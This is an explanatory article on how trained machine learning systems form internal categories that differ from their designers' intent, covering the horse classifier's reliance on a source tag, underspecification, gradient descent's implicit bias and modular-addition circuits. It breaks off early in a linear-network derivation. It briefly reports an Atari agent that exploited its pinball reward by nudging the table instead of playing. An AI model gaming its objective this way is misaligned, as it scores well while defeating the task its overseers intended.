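# Finding a machine learning system's internal categories: from its training objective, its behaviour or its internals

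## Training objectives, internal categories and how they come apart

In machine learning, a computer program's behaviour comes from examples or feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a program that recognises horses in photographs, engineers collect thousands of pictures, label them, choose a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's answers mostly match the labels. The resulting program often works well, but it comes with no explanation of how it works, and it may sort pictures in ways that would surprise the engineers. Finding out how a trained system sorts its inputs has become a research problem of its own, with methods taken from statistics, experimental psychology and neuroscience.

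Everyday talk of a system's "task" doesn't distinguish the training objective from the intended category. The *training objective* is the quantity, exactly as written, that the training procedure lowers or raises. It can be a *loss*, which measures error, or a *reward*, such as the score in a game. The *intended category* is the grouping that the designers had in mind, in this case "horse". An *internal category*, or learned category, is a grouping that the trained system makes and that affects its outputs. The internal category behind the output "horse" may not match the intended one.

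When a system's internal categories differ from those in its training objective, cues are usually the reason. A *cue* is any property of the input that fully or partly predicts the right answer. A mane is a cue to "horse", and so is a show-jumping hurdle. The hurdle is also a *proxy*, because it appears with horses in the training pictures but is not part of a horse.

Each input produces a pattern of numbers inside the system, called activations, and this pattern is the input's *representation*. A *feature* is a property of the input that the system represents, often as one direction in the space of activations, so that the pattern lies further along that direction when the property is stronger. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that many questions about a network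 reduce to which information its representations hold and which information it uses. A network can hold information that it doesn't use. For example, it may represent a watermark in the corner of a photograph but not use it to identify the animal, so the watermark is a feature but plays no part in the internal category.

### What training adjusts

The adjustable numbers are the *weights*. In a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units, they set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Training repeats one step a very large number of times. The procedure runs some training examples through the function, computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is *gradient descent*:

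$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the system's answer with weights $w$, $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch, and $\eta$ a small step size.

These expressions contain pixels, labels and weights, but not the designers' concept of a horse. Each label is only an index, so if "horse" is class 13 of twenty, deleting the word from the files would not change any step of training. A cue gains influence to the extent that relying on it lowers the loss, and relying on a mark that appears only on horse pictures lowers the loss just as relying on a mane does.

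The usual safeguard is to test the finished system on labelled examples held back from training. This exposes *overfitting*, the memorising of accidents in the training examples, but doesn't help much with a deeper problem. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* distinguishes the two. If a misleading cue runs through the whole data set, it raises both the training score and the test score, and a properly trained model can still fail to capture the mechanism that the researchers care about. The programs in the paper's title were meant to recognise a kind of genetic variant but had learned to recognise genes.

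The same gap exists when the training objective is a reward. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that was rewarded with the game score and had learned to play Atari's Video Pinball at an above-human level. The network never used the flippers. It nudged the virtual table, gently enough to avoid a "tilt" penalty, so that the ball passed back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

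### The horse classifier and the source tag

The same paper contains probably the best-known case of a system scoring well with a wrong category. The case involves two image classifiers tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty classes such as "car", "boat" and "horse". One was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and then adapted to the twenty classes. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It summarises the texture and edges in small patches of the picture, pools the summaries over eight regions (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), and applies one set of learned weights per class to the resulting numbers. It is not a neural network, but it is also trained by fitting weights to labelled pictures, so the argument about labels and cues applies to it too.

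*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had already compared the two systems class by class. It used average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that do not. On "sheep" the deep network scored 74.04 and the other system 49.58. On "horse" they scored 81.60 and 80.45, close enough to suggest that both had learned much the same thing.

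Heatmaps showed otherwise. The method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, takes the system's score for "horse" and distributes it backwards through the computation until all of it lies on the pixels. At every step it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, its two sources get relevance 6 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output, and colouring the image by these scores gives the heatmap. Bach and colleagues tested whether such heatmaps show which regions matter to the Fisher vector classifier by scrambling image regions in order of relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

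The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets, came from one horse-themed image repository and carried its copyright mark. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, users of the benchmark had not noticed this for almost a decade.

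A heatmap only suggests which cue a classifier uses, so the researchers tested the cue by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

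Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow and relies on a person noticing the oddity, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search with *spectral relevance analysis*. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks each map to a coarse grid, links each map to its most similar neighbours, and looks for groups in the resulting network. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links indicate the number of groups. If there are $k$ separate groups, $k$ eigenvalues are zero. In real data the groups overlap a little, so one looks for several values near zero followed by a jump. The Fisher vector heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the remaining two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group. The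 same analysis of the photographs themselves also found only one group, so the pattern was hard to find in the data alone. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the analysis with open tools.

The four groups show that the classifier's internal category for horses was something like "a tag in the corner, or hurdles, or a horse with a rider". The usual account of it as a tag detector is incomplete, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The classifier relied on surroundings for other classes too. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the frame, and when the researchers gave it a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

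Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two systems to their design and data. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate numbers for each region of the picture, so it can easily exploit a mark that always appears in the same corner, and the PASCAL collection is small. The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact and they did not test it by changing one factor at a time. The deep network also relied on an irrelevant cue. Because it accepts only square inputs, the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The clustering showed that the network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, which nobody had noticed when inspecting the heatmaps by hand.

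Machine learning researchers call a system that solves a task by using an unintended cue a "Clever Hans predictor", after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums and calendar questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when the questioner was in view, but only 2 out of 35 otherwise. According to Pfungst's account in *Clever Hans*, the horse was responding to small changes in posture and expression that questioners made unknowingly as the taps reached the right number. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the term as another word for a "shortcut" and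 observes that few people have defined it formally.

### Three views of where to look

Researchers disagree about how best to find out what a system has learned. One approach is to study how it was built and trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They take understanding to require a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has one, since three rules are enough for unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games. No such description is known for Go. A handful of rules always leaves out a great deal, because good play depends on many further rules that each matter a little.

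They expect trained networks to resemble Go, because the weights store the world's many arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by clowns. Compression experiments offer some support, since networks for ImageNet did not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters and the small versions were no easier to understand. They therefore recommend studying objectives, architectures and learning rules, which can be described in a page and which engineers can usefully change. They concede that a readable account of a trained network may one day be possible.

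The horse classifier gives evidence both for and against this argument. Its architecture seems to explain why a mark in a fixed corner was so easy to exploit. But nobody could have found the tag in the objective or the code, because it was in the photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves class the data as incompressible. They also set a very high standard for understanding, which is a description good enough to build a working network from. "This classifier relies on a source tag" does not meet that standard, but it is true and useful, even though the system as a whole may have no compact description.

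In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that people can read the weights after all. They propose that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these into small "circuits" that carry out recognisable algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They call these claims speculative. Their most careful example is a family of units in InceptionV1, an image network, that respond to curves, each at a different angle. They give seven kinds of evidence that the units detect curves. For instance, images optimised to excite the units contain curves, as do the photographs that excite them most, and rotating such a photograph shifts the response from one unit to the next. For the last kind, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of it, and the copy behaved much like the original. This bears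 directly on the dispute because Lillicrap and Kording had written that a good intermediate language would let people construct networks by hand, without training.

That is only one early, simple part of one network. For features such as dog heads, several of the seven tests take far more effort, and some units respond to unrelated things (one fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars). Olah and colleagues themselves describe the field as divided over whether meaningful features exist. The dispute is partly about how far interpretations of single neurons can be trusted.

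On a third view, well-designed behavioural tests are enough to find a machine's internal categories, as they were for Pfungst in the case of the horse. The reasoning is that an internal category matters because it affects outputs, so a difference between two categories that never affects any output can be ignored. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, distinguishes functional models, which match only a system's outputs, from mechanistic models, which also match its parts. Someone who takes the third view is content with a functional model. Good behavioural tests also measure more than accuracy. Lindsay notes that errors are more informative than successes because there are many ways to be wrong, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes counterfactual tests, which change one factor in the input, hold the rest fixed, and record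 whether the answer changes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that testing is valid in theory, but argue that an input has too many possible variations to try them all. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a photograph give more than a million combinations, and the tester has to think of the properties first. When the researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network by their scores for each class, the largest differences were in "bird", "dog" and "sheep", not "horse". Once they knew about the tag, they confirmed its effect from behaviour alone, because the Fisher vector classifier found far more of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. Even when the tester knows which property to check, simply splitting the test pictures by that property can mislead. The deep network appeared to depend on hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the jumping horse and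 rider, and hurdles tended to be present when a horse jumped.

They go further and conclude that analysis from observation "does not work". This is too strong, because the paper's most convincing evidence comes from cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car, which are both tests of behaviour. The idea for these tests came from the heatmaps.

This suggests first *deriving* what one can from the objective, the data and the learning rule. That takes little effort and identifies likely proxies, but several different solutions often satisfy an objective equally well (*underspecification*). The next step is to *test* the system on inputs where the known cues disagree. One can then *inspect* activations and weights for cues that nobody thought to list. One still has to *check* any candidate by changing the suspected cue in the input, or the suspected feature in the activations, and seeing whether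 the output changes.

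## Working out what the training objective leaves open

Anyone who knows a system's training objective can ask, before testing the system, what the best possible score would require. The objective determines what all the best-scoring systems have in common, and any differences among them must come from something else, such as the data sample, the network design, the learning rule or chance.

### What the optimum fixes

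Most classifiers train on a loss known as *cross-entropy*. The system gives each possible label $y$ of an input $x$ a probability $q(y\mid x)$, and the penalty is $-\log q$ for the correct label. This is near zero when the system gave that label a probability near one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls. Write $p(x)$ for how often an input occurs in the training distribution (the process that supplies the examples) and $p(y\mid x)$ for how often label $y$ goes with it. The average penalty is

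$$L(q)=-\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q(y\mid x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\big[H(x)+D(x)\big],$$

$$H(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x),\qquad D(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}.$$

The term $H(x)$ is the uncertainty in the data, and no system can change it. The term $D(x)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities are from the true ones. Because $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$,

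$$-D(x)=\sum_y p\,\log\frac{q}{p}\;\le\;\sum_y p\Big(\frac{q}{p}-1\Big)=\sum_y q-\sum_y p=0.$$

So $D(x)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ for every label. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the system outputs the true conditional probabilities. Suppose a picture is so blurred that 70% of the pictures identical to it show horses. Assigning "horse" a probability of 0.7 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9.

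The same result applies to language models that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write their training loss as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text in the training distribution.

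The factor $p(x)$ multiplies the loss on each input, so an input that never occurs in the training distribution adds nothing to the total. The sports car with a horse repository's tag pasted on it is such an input, and a classifier can be optimal whether it labels the image "horse" or "car". Training uses only a finite sample, so it directly constrains the system on even fewer inputs. Held-out examples test the system on other inputs from the training distribution, but not on inputs outside it.

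On inputs that do occur, the training objective can require a system to use a particular cue. If a cue carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks, then $p(y\mid x)$ changes with that cue, and every optimal system has to use it, even if it is only a proxy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from medicine. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and their judgement may have rested on things that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the best classifier for those photographs must use the ink, although the ink will be missing when the classifier helps to make the diagnosis. A different learning rule won't fix this, because the problem is in the training data, where using the ink improves predictions.

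If the rest of the input already determines the label, the cue is redundant, and an optimal system may use it or ignore it. The source tag was nearly redundant, since a horse photograph shows a horse with or without a tag. But real systems fall short of the optimum, and the tag still lowers the loss for a classifier that recognises horses imperfectly. The objective requires an optimal system to use a suspected proxy if the proxy would still change the odds of the label once everything else in the input was known. Otherwise, the objective leaves open whether the system uses it.

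### Many functions fit the training data

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, even with the same training data and model design. They compare this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. The early stage of an epidemic is a simple example. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine only that difference, so $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$ fit them exactly as well as $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$, since both give 0.3. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 23% with the first pair and 40% with the second.

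The training objective can also leave open which cues a classifier uses. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. In training, shape has size 1, colour has size 3, and both have the same sign as the label, so the only inputs are $(1,3)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,-3)$ with label $-1$. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{colour}$ and answers with its sign. Any weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of $-1$, so they all have the same training loss. But some of these weights give the answer $+1$ and others $-1$ on the input $(1,-3)$, where shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$.

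| Weights (shape, colour) | Score on (1, 3) | Score on (1, −3) | Squared length of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1/3) | 1 | −1 | 0.11 |
| (4, −1) | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The first classifier uses only shape and the second only colour. The third counts colour as evidence against the label it always accompanied, and still makes no training errors. The last row has the smallest weights that reach a score of 1. The shortest vector on the line $w_1+3w_2=1$ is at right angles to the line, so it points along $(1,3)$, and dividing by $1^2+3^2=10$ gives the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$. This classifier uses both cues, but when they disagree its score is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, so it follows colour.

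Now shrink colour to 1/3 and change nothing else. The smallest weights become $(0.9,0.3)$, and the conflict input $(1,-\tfrac13)$ scores $0.9-0.1=0.8$. The classifier now follows shape. For cues of size $a$ and $b$ the general formulas are

$$w=\frac{(a,b)}{a^2+b^2},\qquad \text{conflict score}=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

so the numerically larger cue decides. "Larger" here has nothing to do with importance. Someone who measured colour on another scale would get a classifier with a different internal category from the same objects and the same labels. The weight on colour is 0.3 in both versions, even though colour decides the conflict in one and loses it in the other, because a cue's influence is its weight multiplied by its size. Reading the weights alone would miss the difference.

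### Why gradient descent tends to the smallest weights

Nothing in the loss mentions the length of the weights, so it may seem odd that training should favour short ones. The explanation comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied linear classifiers on data that some such classifier can separate without error, with the two-label form of cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the score multiplied by the label. This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent goes on increasing the weights for ever. What settles down is their direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps

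$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a $u$ of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. This holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

This happens because each example moves the weights towards itself (or away from itself, if its label is $-1$) by an amount set by the slope of the loss, which is close to $e^{-u}$. As the scores grow, the examples with the lowest $u$ dominate the sum of these updates, and the weights end up as a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that identifies the shortest separating vector. In the two-cue example, both inputs move the weights along $(1,3)$, so weights that start at zero grow in the direction of $(0.1,0.3)$ from the first step.

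From other starting weights, training can take many steps to settle on colour. One example is $(3,-1)$, which is at right angles to $(1,3)$. Training adds some multiple $s$ of $(1,3)$, so the weights become $(3,-1)+s(1,3)$. The score is then $10s$ on the training input $(1,3)$ and $6-8s$ on the conflict input. The classifier makes no training errors from the first step onwards, but it follows shape until $s$ passes 0.75 and colour after that. With a step size of 0.1, the switch takes roughly 1,800 steps, by which time the training loss has fallen to about 0.0006. Stopping before the switch and stopping after it would therefore give two classifiers with perfect training accuracy but opposite answers on the conflict input.

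Soudry and colleagues show that this slowness is general. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the direction approaches its limit only as $1/\log t$. They saw something similar in a convolutional network for small photographs. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, its training error was already at or near zero, but its error on held-out photographs fell from 9.1% to 8.9%.

The learning rule also affects which cues a system relies on. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the training data has four shape cues of size 1 and one colour cue of size 3, all agreeing with the label. Gradient descent from zero makes each weight proportional to the size of its cue, so when shape and colour conflict, the shape cues contribute $4\times1^2=4$, colour contributes $3^2=9$, and the classification follows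 colour. Under Adam all five weights grow at practically the same rate, so the classification follows shape, which contributes 4 to colour's 3. Soudry and colleagues confirmed on a small data set that Adam had not converged to the shortest separating weights after two million passes, although it had no training errors.

Their theorem covers linear classifiers. It carries over to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer after the pattern of active units has stopped changing. For ordinary deep networks, it is a guide to the kind of factor that determines which of several equally good solutions to the training objective a network learns, and researchers have to find out by experiment which one it learns.

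### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues ran that experiment on a large scale. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with the same data and settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test pictures the copies performed almost equally well, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

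More data did not remove the effect. The researchers also adapted a larger network, already trained on 300 million pictures, to ImageNet 30 times. These copies averaged 86.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on pictures with reduced contrast.

Some of the paper's results are less striking. On ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied by only 0.2 points. Two copies disagreed on 51% of those pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. But average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and systems that are usually wrong can disagree often because there are many possible wrong answers. In a classifier of skin conditions, most of the variation between seeds within a given skin type was no larger than sampling noise would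 produce.

The image results show that the copies differ, but not which cues they use. An experiment on text comes closer to identifying the cues. Researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they compared the score for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model that ignores gender should show no difference. For each of the 100 models, they correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the standard test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. On a second task, deciding what a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.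 So the seed alone changed how far a model relied on a proxy, even though the usual test scores varied little.

In genetics, many variants occur together so regularly that any one can stand in for its neighbours, much as colour stood in for shape. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using different representatives from these clusters of variants. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. Their performance on other participants varied much more, and was only weakly related to their performance on the British ones (rank correlation 0.135).

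Retraining with new seeds is an easy way to detect underspecification, but it can't rule it out. If the copies disagree, the objective and the data allow more than one solution. When the copies agree, the reason may be that the learning rule favours one of several solutions. In the two-cue example, gradient descent ends up following colour from every starting point, so fifty fully trained copies would all agree, even though a classifier that uses only shape fits the data just as well.

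### Identical outputs from different internals

The classifiers so far gave different answers to some input. Two networks can also give the same output to every possible input and still differ inside. Let $h(x)$ be the activations in a network's last hidden layer and $W$ the weights that turn them into outputs. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace the activations with $Ah(x)$ and the weights with $WA^{-1}$. The output is

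$$(WA^{-1})(A\,h(x))=W\,h(x),$$

exactly as before. No objective that depends only on outputs can tell the two apart, and neither can any test of behaviour.

Suppose the last layer of the two-cue classifier has one unit for shape and one for colour, with weights $(0.1,0.3)$. Another network has a unit for shape plus colour and a unit for shape minus colour, with weights $(0.2,-0.1)$. On the conflict input $(1,-3)$, its activations are $-2$ and $4$, and its score is $-0.4-0.4=-0.8$, the same as the first network's. The second network has no unit for shape, but shape is still present as a direction, since it is half the sum of the two units. Someone who looks for directions would therefore find shape in both networks, while someone who inspects units one by one would find it only in the first.

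The amount of freedom depends on the network's design. If the hidden layer is a plain weighted sum of the layer before, the network can absorb any $A$ into the earlier weights. If its units set negative values to zero, as *ReLU* units do, the network can generally absorb only reorderings of the units and scalings by positive factors. A penalty on large weights narrows the choice further but still allows every rotation of a plain weighted-sum layer.

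To someone who holds that only behaviour matters, such differences become relevant only when someone changes the network. An edit or further training can then affect two networks differently, even if they behaved identically before. Switching off the first unit in the network with separate units removes shape and leaves the conflict score at $-0.9$. Doing the same in the network with mixed units removes half of each cue's direction, and the score becomes $-0.4$.

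### Modular addition

Changing coordinates is a minor difference, because the two networks still carry out the same calculation. The calculation can also vary, and modular addition shows how much. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock gives 1 o'clock, because $10+3=13$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 12. There are few enough inputs to test them all, and researchers have studied networks trained on this task more thoroughly than almost any others.

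Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the design behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly all others wrong, so it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Memorising and adding fit the training pairs equally well, but weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, favoured adding. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, they saw no grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also divides the possible solutions into a memorising family and a generalising one, and proposes that only these two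 matter for the loss on this task.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activations to find out how it adds. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a)$ with $w_k=2\pi k/113$. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs using the trigonometric identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. For example, the cosine of the summed angle is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.

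The score for each candidate answer $c$ is a weighted sum of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ over several values of $k$. Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. One term would be enough in principle, but the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The nearest wrong answers differ from term to term, so the sum separates the right answer clearly.

This network used five circles, with frequencies $k$ of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the researchers removed those frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. The circles are internal categories that would be hard to guess from the task. On the circle with $k=14$, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, because $14\times8=112$, which is one less than the modulus, 113.

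Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the "clock" and found another, which they call the "pizza". The pizza also puts the numbers on circles, but then it takes the midpoint of the two input points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice in which the midpoint lies. The scores of the two methods differ by one factor:

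$$\text{clock: }\cos w_k(a+b-c),\qquad \text{pizza: }\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor drops to zero when the two inputs are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network needs several circles to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A clock network still had 100% accuracy with three. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

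Both networks learned addition modulo 59 from the same kind of data and answered every pair correctly, but their designs differed. The clock has to multiply quantities, which a transformer's attention layers can do, since they weigh information from one position by its relation to another. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues gradually turned attention down from full strength to a constant, the networks switched from clock to pizza at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched after a smaller reduction. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clean circles in their input representations, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did.

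The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answer for every input, but their scores differ, so they are not a perfect example of identical outputs. An observer who saw the scores could tell the algorithms apart by checking whether confidence depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$, but the answers alone would not be enough.

Whether they count as two algorithms is disputed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit with frequency 11 has a wave that repeats every 6 numbers, so it responds equally to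 0, 6, 12 and other multiples of 6. Its internal category is roughly "remainder near 0 when divided by 6". With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the category is less exact. McCracken and colleagues call this inexact group an *approximate coset*. On their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to such a group, and the network picks the number that the groups have in common.

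The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with the modulus, and it did in clock circuits, pizza circuits and plain layered networks. In the plain networks, the researchers could replace every unit with the simple wave that the theory describes without losing accuracy. Deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. The researchers acknowledge that clock and pizza circuits compute these groups in very different ways, and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order using different data structures. They also can't explain why networks with learned input representations use only a handful of frequencies when simpler networks use all of them.

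The two papers are compatible because their explanations serve different purposes. McCracken and colleagues explain which groups of numbers the network treats alike, and their answer is the same for both designs. Predicting where the network will be least confident, or what will happen when someone removes a circle, requires the distinction between clock and pizza.

Some apparent differences between networks come from how they are analysed. Networks that *multiply* modulo a prime had seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers analysing them in coordinates suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents: 2 is $3^2$, 6 is $3^3$, and their product is $3^5$, which is 5. In coordinates based on these exponents, the representation is sparse and shows that the network multiplies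 by adding on a clock. Similar internals can also arise under a different objective. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that learns to produce an image of the answer by removing noise.

Kumar and colleagues (2025) study the same question in networks that each draw a single picture. Two such networks can draw the same image with differently organised representations. One may represent a regularity of the picture, such as its symmetry, in a single place. Another may split it across several unconnected places (a *fractured* representation) and mix it with unrelated properties (an *entangled* one). Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce the second kind, even when the output is right. Networks that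 draw one picture are very different from large models, and extending the hypothesis to large models is a conjecture.

One way to reduce this freedom is to add terms to the objective. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs and are promoting their own method, point out that standard training rewards only prediction, so it doesn't push a network to form representations that people can read. Their language model, Steerling-8B, also learns to predict labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and its output is a sum of contributions from concepts plus a remainder. They report benchmark results within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The extra terms ensure that every network trained this way has a channel that goes with the label "sports". But a channel can predict its label well and still carry other information. Madsen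 and colleagues acknowledge that the "sports" channel might also encode gender, in which case its name would describe only part of the internal category.

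## Deriving the learned categories from the objective, the data and the learning rule

The training objective alone often allows several solutions. In some simple systems, the data and the learning rule narrow these down to one, and anyone who has the training data can calculate before training starts which categories the system will form and in what order.

### Living things in a linear network

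Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out the clearest case in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. In this *deep linear network*, one set of weights turns the input into hidden activations, a second set turns those into outputs, and every unit only adds up its weighted inputs. A single set of weights could compute the same functions, but adding the second changes how the network learns.

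Here is a slightly enlarged version of the paper's example:

| | Grow | Move | Have roots | Fly | Swim | Have bark | Have petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table has no column for "animal" or "plant". To find the groupings in it, count the properties that each pair of items shares:

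$$K=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

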